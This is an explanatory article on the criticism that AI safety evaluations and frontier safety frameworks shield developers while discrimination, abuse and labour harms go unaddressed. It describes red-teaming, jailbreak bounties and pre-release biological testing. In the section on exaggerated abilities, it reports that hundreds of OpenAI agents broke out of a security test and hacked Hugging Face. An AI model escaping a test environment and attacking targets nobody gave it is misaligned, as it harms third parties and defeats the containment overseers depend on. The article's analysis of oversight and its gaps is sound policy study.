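# The criticism that AI safety evaluations and frontier safety frameworks protect developers while present-day harms go unaddressed

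## What safety evaluations and frontier safety frameworks are

A safety evaluation is a test of whether an AI model's abilities or behaviour are dangerous. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will test its most advanced models for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. Both practices developed out of concern about catastrophic risk, meaning mass death or very large damage, for example through AI-assisted biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control over AI. The first framework appeared in 2023. By 2026 most leading Western developers had one, and California law required the largest of them to publish one and follow it.

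Critics of both practices argue that testing for catastrophes makes companies look responsible whether or not it reduces any harm, while discrimination, abuse and exploited labour continue. Among the best known of these critics is Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who co-led Google's AI ethics team until 2020 and then founded the Distributed AI Research Institute. The criticism combines the claims that the frameworks are weak, that they protect the companies, and that they cause the neglect of other harms. A person could accept any of these claims and reject the rest, since a strict framework might still shield the company from regulation, and a weak one might not reduce work on discrimination.

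### Four kinds of check

People use "safety testing" for several activities that produce quite different evidence.

A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risk, describes a typical one in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). It asked OpenAI's newest model difficult questions about laboratory work with viruses, and the model answered about 61% correctly, against 21.6% for human experts. Testers often switch off some or all of a model's safeguards for such tests, because refusals would make the model look less capable than it is. Developers do most of this testing, but outside nonprofits such as SecureBio and METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute also do some.

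In red-teaming, people or automated systems act as attackers and look for flaws, often for a way around the safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that over 100 experts helped to produce, treats this as a separate method and explains that a red team can adapt its attack to the system, which a fixed set of questions cannot do. Anthropic, for example, pays outsiders who find "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to break its rules. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company has also built an automated attacker and compared its results with those of the outsiders on the company's biological-weapons filters. A red team that finds nothing has not shown that the risk is low, because the outcome depends a good deal on who is in the team, what instructions they have and how many attempts they get.

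Bias and content tests examine how a model responds to ordinary or offensive requests, such as whether it treats groups differently or writes harassment on demand. University groups build many of these tests, and both they and the developers run them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card on nine developers, grades companies on Stanford University's HELM Safety benchmark and similar tests under current harms, and on their tests for dangerous capabilities under risk assessment. But even bias tests only score a model's responses to prepared prompts. Finding out how many people a system has hurt requires incident reports, surveys or court records, which none of the methods described so far supplies.

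An audit examines the company. The auditor checks whether the developer did what its framework promised, who made the decisions and on what evidence. Audits are the least developed of the four. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues found no standardised external audits of compliance with frameworks. That September, executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a document at the White House pledging to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as reported in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. The same month, Anthropic brought in the consulting firm Accenture, whose evaluators were to have access similar to that of employees. NPR reported that no law at the time required developers to submit to outside evaluation.

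### How a framework works

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve published frameworks and identifies nine recurring components, which form a procedure when put in order. Only half of the frameworks contain all nine.

The developer first names a danger and describes a plausible way a model could cause it, which specialists call a threat model. The usual dangers are biological weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI development by automating the research.

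Next the developer sets a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which the framework requires added safeguards or a halt. Google DeepMind, for instance, works out the smallest set of abilities a model would need to cause the harm and sets the threshold there. Most developers define their thresholds in words, but two of the twelve, xAI and Magic, rely heavily on benchmark scores.

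Developers then test their models, usually before release and in many cases also during training and after release. Seven of the twelve developers state that they will try to draw out the model's full ability, so that weak testing does not understate the danger. Because no test is exact, developers may also act before they are sure a model has crossed a threshold. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" below its actual thresholds, and Bengio and colleagues record that in 2025 several companies added safeguards because they could not rule out that a new model had crossed one.

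There are two kinds of safeguards. Security measures protect the model's weights, the trained numbers that in effect are the model, from theft. Deployment safeguards limit what users can get from the model. Developers train it to refuse some requests, add separate filters called classifiers to block dangerous questions and answers, monitor for misuse, and vet customers before giving them fuller access.

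A person or committee, nearly always inside the company, then decides whether the remaining risk is low enough for release. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the threat models, but the company's leadership can override the group. The Future of Life Institute wants that power removed. Nine of the twelve frameworks include conditions for holding back a release, and eight include conditions for stopping development.

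Last, the developer publishes a report, usually called a "system card" or "model card", with the test results and a description of the safeguards. The developer largely decides how much detail to include.

The core of this procedure is what researchers call an if-then commitment, in which the developer commits to taking certain measures if a model has a certain ability. This approach is attractive because people who disagree about whether a danger will arrive can still agree on what to do if it does. However, a framework requires little until a test comes back positive, so its effect depends almost entirely on where the developer sets the threshold and how well it tests the model.

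### A biological-weapons threshold in use

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, "High" for abilities that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" for abilities that could open unprecedented ones. For biological and chemical weapons, according to the wording METR reproduces, a model is High if it can give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices (people with only basic relevant training) that enables them to create a known threat. "Counterfactual" means that the help must go beyond what the same novices could have got from the tools available in 2021, so a model that only repeats a textbook does not meet the High threshold. A model is Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, once connected to laboratory equipment, it can complete the whole process of making a dangerous agent without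 human intervention.

A model rated High may be released once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model rated Critical needs safeguards while it is still in development. Companies define these labels differently. Under Meta's framework, according to a summary by Bengio and colleagues, the company does not release a model rated "high".

In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI applied these rules to GPT-6.2 Astra. SecureBio received access on 26 October. Besides running question-and-answer tests, it examined whether the model could help someone get a dangerous sequence past the screening that DNA manufacturers apply to orders. A version without any biological safeguards scored 69.8% on this task. SecureBio then tested a version that lacked only the outer filters, to see whether the model itself would refuse. It refused 2.1% of the requests, whereas earlier OpenAI models had refused all of them.

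SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings on 30 October. OpenAI then supplied a corrected version of the model that refused every request even with the filters off. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, and the model went on sale on 17 November. Versions with the full production safeguards had refused the task throughout, so the fault was in a second layer of defence, which would matter if an attacker got past the first. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), OpenAI's system card rated the model High for biology and chemistry. Four months earlier, OpenAI had written more cautiously in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that it was "treating" its models as High.

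Defenders of the practice see this as close to the best outcome, since an outsider found a hole and the developer closed it before releasing the model to the public. Still, getting from the scores to a verdict takes a fair amount of judgement, because the threshold concerns what a novice could achieve with the model's help, whereas most of the tests measure what the model itself knows or can do. "Uplift trials", which compare novices who attempt a task with the model's help to novices who lack it, measure the novice's ability more directly. METR notes that Anthropic ran such trials on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Even these trials cannot settle the matter, because that would require letting the novices build the weapon.

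### From voluntary policies to legal duties

METR proposed such policies in 2023, and Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September of that year. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework followed in December, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic's policy had reached version 3.4 by 2026, according to METR's *Published company policies*, and OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework.

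The practice spread through the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. Sixteen companies signed at first, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI of France and Zhipu of China. The commitments, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), are voluntary. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" before the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. In the extreme case, it agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all. The companies also promised to help users recognise AI-generated images and sound and to prioritise research on "societal risks", but they did not have to include either promise in their frameworks.

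Four more companies joined later. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty had published a framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA, Cohere, Magic, Naver and G42. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six signatories that had not published one, including Mistral and Zhipu, and two, IBM and Samsung, that had published other kinds of documents instead. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute was still urging Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, to publish a framework, along with Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, which had not signed at Seoul.

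California's SB 53, most of it in force since 1 January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. According to a law firm's summary, Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025), this requirement applies to companies that have used more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations to train a model and had annual revenue above $500 million. Each developer chooses the thresholds in its own framework. New York and Illinois have adopted similar measures, as Singer, Bateman and colleagues note in *Trust but Verify* (2026), and the European Union has related rules for the most advanced models.

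### Present-day harms

Present-day harms are injuries or losses that AI systems already cause to identifiable people or groups. They come about in very different ways.

- **Discrimination.** In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Gebru found that commercial programs for telling a person's sex from a photograph were wrong for up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and for no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.
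- **Sexual abuse imagery.** People use image generators to make intimate pictures of others without their consent.
- **Fraud and blackmail.** Criminals use AI-generated text, voices and images to deceive or threaten their victims.
- **Exploited labour.** *Time* magazine reported in 2023 that workers in Kenya had earned less than $2 an hour labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for a filter that OpenAI wanted.
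- **Self-harm.** Bereaved families have sued OpenAI, Google and others, alleging that chatbots encouraged or affirmed a relative's self-harm before a suicide; these remain allegations until a court decides them.

Such harms do happen, but how often is much less clear. Bengio and colleagues call the criminal uses and the intimate imagery well documented, yet find little systematic data on their prevalence or severity. Catastrophic risks also have a basis in present-day events. Attackers already use AI in cyberattacks, which are a standard subject of the frameworks, and the same ability that causes one firm to lose its data today could in a worse case shut down a power grid.

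### Ethics washing and safetywashing

Critics suspected companies of advertising virtue to avoid rules before frontier safety frameworks existed. In the late 2010s, when technology companies were publishing ethical principles and setting up ethics boards, critics began to speak of "ethics washing". The term is modelled on "greenwashing", in which a firm presents itself as kind to the environment because that is cheaper than changing what it does. Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher who sat on the expert group that wrote the European Union's AI ethics guidelines, made the charge against those guidelines in 2019. He argued that industry was encouraging ethical debate to delay binding law.

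"Safetywashing", modeled on "greenwashing", means presenting something as a contribution to safety when it does little to reduce risk. The word came into use around 2022, mostly among people who feared catastrophe from AI and thought the companies were only pretending to share that fear. Some of them applied it to companies that used "safety" to mean polite, unbiased output. Gebru and her allies make nearly the opposite complaint, that talk of catastrophe has taken over the word "safety" while biased output has not been fixed. Critics of greenwashing can usually measure a firm's emissions, but researchers have no agreed measure of how safe an AI company is, so it is hard to tell either camp's accusations from a disagreement about which dangers matter.

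## The criticism as Gebru and others state it

Gebru made that complaint ten months before any company published a frontier safety framework. In a November 2022 essay for *Wired*, she criticized effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with the money they have, and whose donors were funding much of the research called "AI safety". She argued that people who said they feared an all-powerful AI were funding the race to build one in the hope of making it benevolent, and that the resulting models were doing harm in the meantime.

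Gebru also had personal reasons to distrust a company's checks on itself. At Google she had co-written a paper, usually called "Stochastic Parrots", on the dangers of large language models, including the biases they absorb from their training text. She lost her job in 2020 after refusing to take her name off the paper. According to TIME, Gebru says Google fired her, while Google says she resigned.

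### Talk of extinction

On 28 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training any AI system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Gebru and her named co-authors on the parrots paper replied three days later in a statement from her institute, DAIR (2023). They agreed with parts of the letter, such as marking synthetic images and text so that people can recognise them. They objected that it dwelt on imagined "powerful digital minds" and left out harms already under way, including the exploitation of workers, the mass taking of other people's data and the concentration of power in a few companies. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and model designs, and holding them accountable for what their products produce. They also wanted the people affected by these systems, such as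 migrants at automated borders and workers who filter violent material, to have a say.

Margaret Mitchell, one of the co-authors, made the point about interests more sharply, telling Reuters that the letter set out priorities and a story about AI that benefited the institute's supporters (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). Elon Musk's foundation was a major donor to the institute, and Musk started an AI company that year. Neither Mitchell's comment nor the joint statement was about evaluations, and the letter came from a campaigning group and asked the companies to stop.

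By the autumn of 2026 Gebru was talking mostly about the companies' motives. In *The real danger of AI*, a conversation with Duran (2026), she described a coded message in what AI executives and their investors say, which is that AI will bring utopia if the good guys control it and an apocalypse if anyone else does. She tied the louder warnings of 2026 to the share offerings that OpenAI and Anthropic were planning and to the defence contracts they wanted. She also said the companies were using the warnings as an excuse not to offer shares, but Anthropic offered them two weeks later. Her explanation is hard to test because it fits a share sale and its postponement equally well. Her own recollections also suggest that some of the fear is sincere, since Musk told her in 2015, when there was far less to sell, that AI could kill every human being and climate change could not. Most of the criticism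 still applies if the fear is sincere, because it depends only on the companies profiting from the warnings.

Gebru's most recent version of the criticism concerns governments. In a CNN interview summarised in Fakti.bg's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue*, she objected to treating AI mainly as a matter of national security. She said this framing pushes discrimination and opaque decision-making into the background and can take decisions about AI out of public debate.

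### Self-regulation, liability and testing

Gebru's remarks on self-regulation are more relevant to the frameworks. In 2022 she said that she wanted a law requiring technology companies to prove their case to the public, as Fortune (2022) reported. A year later, according to Fortune (2023), she said that companies would not regulate themselves without outside pressure.

She combined these ideas on 1 October 2026, two days after the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary safety agreement at the White House. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she said that Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were advertising their systems as superintelligent when they should be discussing how faulty those systems are. She said they were lobbying for "self-policing and self-regulation" to avoid liability under existing laws. She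 called this regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it.

One objection to part of this criticism is that Amodei publicly asked in June 2026 for binding regulation of AI, modelled on the rules for aircraft, cars and drugs. A columnist who shares Gebru's suspicion answers in the Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026) that the industry welcomes regulation so long as the industry has designed it, and points to Altman's stated preference for a "lighter touch". To tell whether a company's request is sincere or tactical, one can look at what the company does when a legislature proposes a rule it did not draft.

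Gebru has said less about testing itself. She told Satyanarayana (2026), in *Timnit Gebru*, that her field had become "corporate-driven and sloppy" and that researchers were neglecting basic practices, such as keeping test questions out of a model's training data. A model that has seen the questions can recite the answers. This is a fair complaint about AI research in general, but its effect on safety evaluations depends on the test. Leaked questions make a model look more dangerous than it is on a test of dangerous knowledge, which errs on the side of caution. But if the test measures whether the model refuses harmful requests, leaked questions make it look safer than it is, which supports the charge that testing makes developers look good.

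More radically, Gebru also opposes the pursuit of general-purpose models. She holds that nobody can test a system for safety if it has no defined task. She wants researchers to work "context by context, community by community", as she put it in a talk that Stanford HAI reported.

The 2022 and 2023 statements on effective altruism and the pause letter are about talk of extinction, as is most of the conversation with Duran. The remarks on self-policing and liability apply to frameworks by implication, and only the remarks on sloppy practice and undefined systems are about tests. Gebru is the best-known person associated with the charge that safety evaluations protect developers, but much of that charge comes from other people.

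### What other critics add

Emily Bender, a linguist and another co-author of the parrots paper, told the magazine Gulan (2026) that "AI" is not one thing and that it makes no sense to regulate it as one. She thinks regulation should deal with the people and organisations that act, and that lawmakers should begin by checking which existing rights, such as privacy, need strengthening. If Bender is right, a capability evaluation examines the wrong thing, because it gives the public information about a model but very little about the company that sells it. An audit of the company would come closer to what she wants.

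Several critics worry that talk about what AI might do lets its makers avoid blame. Rumman Chowdhury, a data scientist who once led Twitter's team on machine-learning ethics, uses the phrase "moral outsourcing" for speaking of an AI system as if it made choices, so that blame falls on the product. Talia Ringer, a computer scientist, applied this idea to lobbying in a September 2026 opinion piece for the website Truthout. According to its headline, AI company leaders use fear to lobby for regulations that suit them, and the subheading includes a warning against letting the companies "launder responsibility" for their tools.

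The philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, asked instead who decides what counts as safety, in the journal *Science* in 2023. They noted that large AI companies said they were investing heavily in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from existing products. Without dismissing the dangers of advanced AI, they argued that purely technical research could not limit current or future dangers, because both depend on the institutions and people around a system. A developer could answer most of their criticism, but not Gebru's, by widening its safety work.

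In 2022 Deborah Raji, a computer scientist who studies audits, and her colleagues compared algorithm audits with audits in finance, health and environmental regulation. They concluded that audits alone were unlikely to make anyone accountable, and that much depended on how the institutions around them worked. Raji's work turns the complaint that companies test themselves into practical questions about who appoints the outside tester and what happens after a bad result.

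Bender and Alex Hanna, a sociologist at Gebru's institute, have taken the argument furthest into politics. Their book *The AI Con* contrasts the industry's claims with what KQED calls the "real-world harms" behind them. In May 2026, they and the researcher Nathalie Maréchal criticized in detail a panel on AI as an existential threat that Senator Bernie Sanders had hosted, in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (Bender and Hanna, 2026). Sanders does not fit the theory of capture well, because his fear of extinction did not make him lenient toward the companies. By September he wanted to ban superintelligence altogether, as an interviewer notes in Between The Lines' *AI Potential Danger Provokes Calls for Development Slow Down, Regulation*.

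Others accept only part of the criticism. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington nonprofit, said in the same interview that her organisation works on people's present experience of AI, not on runaway self-improvement. But she attributed both sets of problems to developers making decisions too fast. If so, giving developers more time for safety testing would help with both. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, write that rules for a handful of frontier companies may be necessary but will be "wholly incomplete" for the wider problems of surveillance and concentrated markets. They would have a new federal agency handle both jobs, including enforcing safety testing.

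### The argument in steps

Assembled from these statements, the full argument has six premises. Different evidence bears on each.

1. *Developers choose which dangers their frameworks cover, and they choose mainly catastrophic ones.* Anyone can check this against the published frameworks. A company that measures discrimination or abuse thoroughly under some other policy would weaken the point without refuting it.
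2. *Passing the tests does not show that a model is safe.* Harm of a kind that the developer had tested for, caused by a model that had passed, would support this. A record of test results that regularly predicted what went wrong in use would count against it.
3. *The frameworks oblige developers to do little, and a bad result seldom changes what they do.* Here the evidence is the wording of the commitments and the history of particular releases. OpenAI's repair of GPT-6.2 Astra after SecureBio's findings shows that results sometimes matter, though one case says nothing about how often.
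4. *Publishing tests and frameworks makes developers look responsible all the same.* Surveys of voters or legislators could measure this. Short of that, there are the occasions on which a company cites its framework to a court, a committee or a customer.
5. *Lawmakers and courts therefore demand less of developers than they otherwise would.* This is the hardest premise to establish, because it compares the actual law with the law that would exist if nobody had written a framework. Lobbying records, successive drafts of bills and the reasoning in judgments are the best substitutes.
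6. *Money, staff and attention that go to catastrophic risk would otherwise have gone to present-day harms.* Budgets and staff numbers over several years would bear on this. If spending on both had risen together, the premise would be in trouble.

The conclusion is that safety evaluations and frontier safety frameworks protect developers while present-day harms go unaddressed.

If "while" in this criticism means only that developers are protected at the same time as present-day harms are neglected, a critic has to show only that the harms continue and that the frameworks leave them out. If it means that the safety work helps cause the neglect, the critic needs evidence of crowding out or of weaker law, which is much harder to get. The critic also needs the premises about poor tests and weak commitments to show that the protection is undeserved, since a company whose framework did reduce risk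 would be entitled to some credit for it.

### Exaggerated abilities and borrowed credibility

Gebru usually adds to these premises that AI is far less capable than the companies claim. According to MDZ's *Por qué el discurso apocalíptico de la IA*, she says that OpenAI uses advances in mathematics to impress ordinary people and spread a false story about superintelligence, and that politicians then act on press releases without consulting mathematicians.

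In late 2026, that claim is hard to defend as a reason to ignore the dangers. AI models often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that AI helped find followed in November. OpenAI's newest model outscores human experts on SecureBio's virus questions. Common Dreams' *AI Firms Can and Must Face Liability for 'Dangerous, Unvetted Products'* reports that in July hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke out of a security test and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

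Gebru is right that no model is all-knowing. The July attack also supports her description of the systems as faulty, because the agents attacked targets that nobody had given them. But software can be both unreliable and dangerous, and models now have the abilities that capability evaluations test for.

The charge that safety work lends developers credibility doesn't depend on models being weak. A drug company can use a badly run trial to deflect criticism whether its drug does nothing or is very potent, and the trial's flaws matter more if the drug is potent. Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, under President Biden, reasons in this way. In WBOI's *Former federal regulator says existing laws already apply to AI* (2026), she said the companies' voluntary commitments were "laughably toothless" given the serious dangers they themselves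 describe, and she argued that laws against hacking and defective products already cover AI. David Robinson, who had recently left OpenAI's safety team, also takes the dangers seriously. He called the White House agreement "no substitute for hard law", according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026).

The question of ability does matter to the charge of neglect. If the catastrophes were imaginary, researchers could move from studying them to working on discrimination without losing anything useful. Since the hazards are real, a critic who wants to move people and money has to argue that the present balance is wrong and say what should be given up.

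### The same charge from people who fear extinction

Some campaigners who want governments to ban superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) also accuse METR, the UK's AI Security Institute and the British organisation Apollo Research of lending credibility to the companies whose models they evaluate. These campaigners believe the models are powerful and the danger is extreme, so they want the companies stopped rather than their models tested.

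They argue that a test result is useful only if somebody has to act on it. Evaluators assume that developers will hold back a model with dangerous abilities, but no law requires developers to do so when an outside tester finds those abilities. Evaluation also takes up people and donations that could have gone into campaigning for such a law. This is the earlier crowding-out argument, applied to the campaign for a ban instead of work on present-day harms.

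The campaigners also say that evaluation puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. A developer may now continue until someone shows that a particular model is dangerous, even though evaluators admit that their tests cannot show that a model is safe. The campaigners want developers to prove safety before building anything. Gebru asked for something similar in 2022, for quite different reasons.

They also complain that evaluators lack independence from developers. Developers decide which outsiders get access to a model, for how long and under what confidentiality terms, and some evaluators reportedly keep quiet for fear of losing access. Staff also move between the evaluators and the companies. Officials may take an evaluator's silence about extinction as a sign that there is no urgent need to act.

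Defenders of the evaluators reply that laws on frontier AI now exist and that evaluators helped to bring them about. They argue that a legislature can hardly require a test nobody knows how to run, but once outside groups have worked out the methods and hired the staff, a law need only make compulsory what companies have been doing by choice. They compare this with drug regulation in the United States. Since 1938, drug makers have had to show regulators that a new drug is safe, and the requirement to show that it works came only in 1962. Both times, Congress acted after a disaster and built on institutions it already had. The defenders also justify the movement of staff on the grounds that few people understand these systems and that financial regulators also hire from banks.

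Each side is partly right about the law. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to follow their own frameworks, but it does not give outside evaluators a right of access, as the campaigners complain.

The claim that evaluators make binding law easier to pass is a prediction, and the early signs are mixed. Ramzanali and Lenhart list compulsory testing before release and public support for independent evaluators among the ideas circulating in Washington, and both would build on existing groups' methods. They also list an industry body that would regulate its own members, modeled on the one for American stockbrokers, which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed and Altman and Musk praised. The same evaluators could work under either arrangement, so their expertise makes a law easier to write but not stricter.

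## Which harms the frameworks and tests leave out

Critics start from the premise that developers decide which dangers their frameworks cover and choose mainly catastrophic ones. This description of the frameworks is largely accurate. Bengio and colleagues compare the twelve frameworks that developers published or updated in 2025, which list similar risks.

| Risk | Frameworks that list it, out of twelve |
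|---|---|
| Biological or chemical weapons | 11 (all but Cohere) |
| Cyberattack | 10, plus Cohere, which names malware |
| AI that automates AI research, copies itself or escapes human control | 9 (all but Meta, NVIDIA and Cohere) |
| Manipulation or persuasion | 3 (Google DeepMind, NVIDIA and G42) |
| Unlawful discrimination | 2 (NVIDIA and Cohere) |
| Child sexual exploitation | 1 (Cohere) |

Some entries are open-ended, such as Naver's "misuse", which gives biochemical weapons as an example but, read generously, could cover other abuses. No entry names the pay of data workers or pollution from data centres, though, and Bengio and colleagues say that unlawful surveillance and intimate images made without consent get less emphasis, even though both are prominent risks.

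### The two exceptions

The chipmaker NVIDIA, which also releases AI models, lists "unlawful discrimination at scale" as a risk alongside cyberattack, weapons and manipulation. It gives each model a risk score from 1 to 5. At 1 or 2, engineers only document the test results. At 3, they also document the steps taken to reduce the risk, and the company reviews these periodically. A score of 4 requires a detailed risk assessment and approval from the head of the business unit. At 5, an independent committee must approve the assessment, and NVIDIA gives its own AI ethics committee as an example. A model that discriminates on a large scale could therefore go to a committee, but that committee may be NVIDIA's own, and it is free to approve the model.

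By contrast, the framework from Cohere, a Canadian company that sells models to businesses, covers both malicious use, such as malware and child sexual exploitation, and harm "in ordinary, non-malicious use", such as output that leads to an illegal discriminatory outcome. Cohere rates the likelihood and severity of each harm in its context, from low to very high. Some safeguards apply to every system, and others depend on what the customer is using the model for. Of the twelve frameworks, Cohere's comes closest to the context-by-context testing that Gebru calls for, though Cohere is one of the smaller developers.

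### A biased hiring model under a typical framework

*Whose Safety?* (2026), which Silva wrote with Serena Oduro of the Data & Society Research Institute, argues that under most frameworks no finding about racial harm can trigger any action, even in housing, employment or criminal justice.

Suppose a developer is about to release a general-purpose model that, when asked to rank job applications, puts applicants with typically Black names below equally qualified applicants with typically white ones. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks an ability if the resulting risk meets five criteria: there is a plausible route to severe harm, someone can measure the ability, the harm would be severe, the harm is "net new" compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and its effects are immediate or impossible to remedy.

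Testers can easily measure hiring bias by changing the names on otherwise identical applications and comparing the rankings. OpenAI's severity criterion is harder to meet, because it requires the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. Damage would reach $200 billion if 20 million people each lost $10,000. Hiring bias might well fail the "net new" criterion too, because employers discriminated long before 2021. However, OpenAI counts an old harm as new if AI makes it possible on a new scale or at a new cost.

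The framework therefore excludes hiring bias at the first step, so the company doesn't write a threat model or set a threshold for it. Somebody at the company may still test for it, but without a threshold, a bad result doesn't require anyone to add safeguards or give the internal Safety Advisory Group grounds under the framework to advise against release. If the same model scores low on biology, cyberattack and self-improvement, the developer can release it and still comply fully with its framework.

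A lower threshold would not obviously change this. In 2026 OpenAI also used a second document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. Its definition of severe harm includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses from a single incident. If a million applicants lost $1,000 each, their losses would total $1 billion but would come from a million separate decisions.

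Discrimination is hard to fit into most frameworks partly because of how they are designed. A capability threshold suits a danger that appears when models gain a new ability. Models have been able to rank job applications for years, and a more capable model need not be more biased. The harm comes from a pattern in the model's errors and from an employer who relies on the model. To cover discrimination, a framework would need another kind of trigger, perhaps a maximum gap between groups on a fixed set of applications. NVIDIA and Cohere show that such a provision is possible, since they avoid the problem by rating risk instead of ability, but the other ten developers have not written one.

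### How OpenAI dropped persuasion

The harms a framework covers can also change. The first version of OpenAI's framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion, and a model would have reached the Critical level if its output could get almost anyone to act on a belief contrary to their own interests. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025, explaining that the framework was for severe harms that met specific criteria and that persuasion did not meet them. The company said it would instead handle the risk through its published rules for how models should behave, limits on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse, including covert influence operations.

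Fortune (2025) reported that some experts praised OpenAI for volunteering an updated framework with clearer categories, while others objected to the removal of persuasion. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) agreed that much of the answer to persuasive AI has to come from society at large, but he did not think this relieved OpenAI of responsibility. OpenAI could have moved persuasion to the framework's new "research categories", which cover dangers that do not yet meet its five criteria but that the company continues to study. It included nuclear weapons in these categories but left persuasion out.

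Five months later, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its framework, for cases where the expected harm is on a severe scale. Two leading developers had thus reached opposite decisions in the same year from much the same evidence, which supports the critics' point that developers choose which harms to cover. By 2026 OpenAI had also brought manipulation back. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* names manipulation as one of four risks, the same four named in the European Union's code of practice, probably because the law required it. OpenAI describes three tiers of ability for cyberattack, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation, where it calls its approach "exploratory".

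OpenAI has a reasonable argument for this. It believes that monitoring after release works better than testing beforehand, and an influence campaign is easier to spot across a thousand accounts than in a single answer from a model. But manipulation has no risk tiers, so there is no level at which a test result would require OpenAI to do anything. For now, that puts manipulation in much the same position as the hiring bias.

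### What researchers found when they counted the tests

Frameworks govern only some of the tests developers run, so a harm missing from every framework may still get plenty of testing. Researchers have tried to measure how much testing such harms get.

In an early count, *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (2024), Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, collected more than 200 safety evaluations that researchers had applied to generative AI between January 2018 and December 2023. They sorted the evaluations by type of risk, by medium (text, images, sound or video), and by how much of the surrounding situation each took into account. Nearly all the evaluations tested text. Four tested audio output and none tested video, although convincing synthetic voices already existed. Most examined a model's output in isolation, and few examined what happens when people use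 the model or how it affects society more widely.

The distribution of tests across risks does not fit the critics' account very well. Ninety-five of the evaluations dealt with unfair representation or toxic language. Malicious use, which includes both fraud and weapons, was among the areas with the fewest tests, along with social and environmental harm and damage to people's autonomy. So at the end of 2023, researchers had more ready-made tests for offensive language than for help with weapons. But the bias tests were narrow. Nearly a quarter of the 95 measured whether a model associated certain jobs with men and others with women, and six of those measured nothing else. The DeepMind team found little coverage of disability, age, religion or nationality.

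The largest study so far, *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), examined 186 reports that developers issued when they released a model and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. It scored each report from 0 to 3 on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. A 0 meant no mention, a 1 a vague remark, a 2 a concrete result with little explanation, and a 3 enough detail to understand and interpret the result. Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64.

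That gap probably overstates the difference. Reuel and colleagues searched for outside papers on each subject by name and kept only peer-reviewed ones, but they included a developer's report because the company had released a model. A paper about bias will naturally score higher on bias than a general announcement. The scores also measure how fully someone reported a test, not whether the test was good.

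Comparing each developer with its own past avoids most of this problem. Meta described its bias tests in some detail for its early models, up to Llama 2, but only vaguely for its most recent release, and the study found similar declines at Google and Anthropic. Across all developers, the average for bias reporting fell from 1.0 in the third quarter of 2023 to 0.23 a year later. It rose to 1.09 in the third quarter of 2025, but that quarter included only 11 models, so this is weak evidence of a recovery. Reporting on environmental impact fell and stayed low, averaging 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 and 0.18 three years later.

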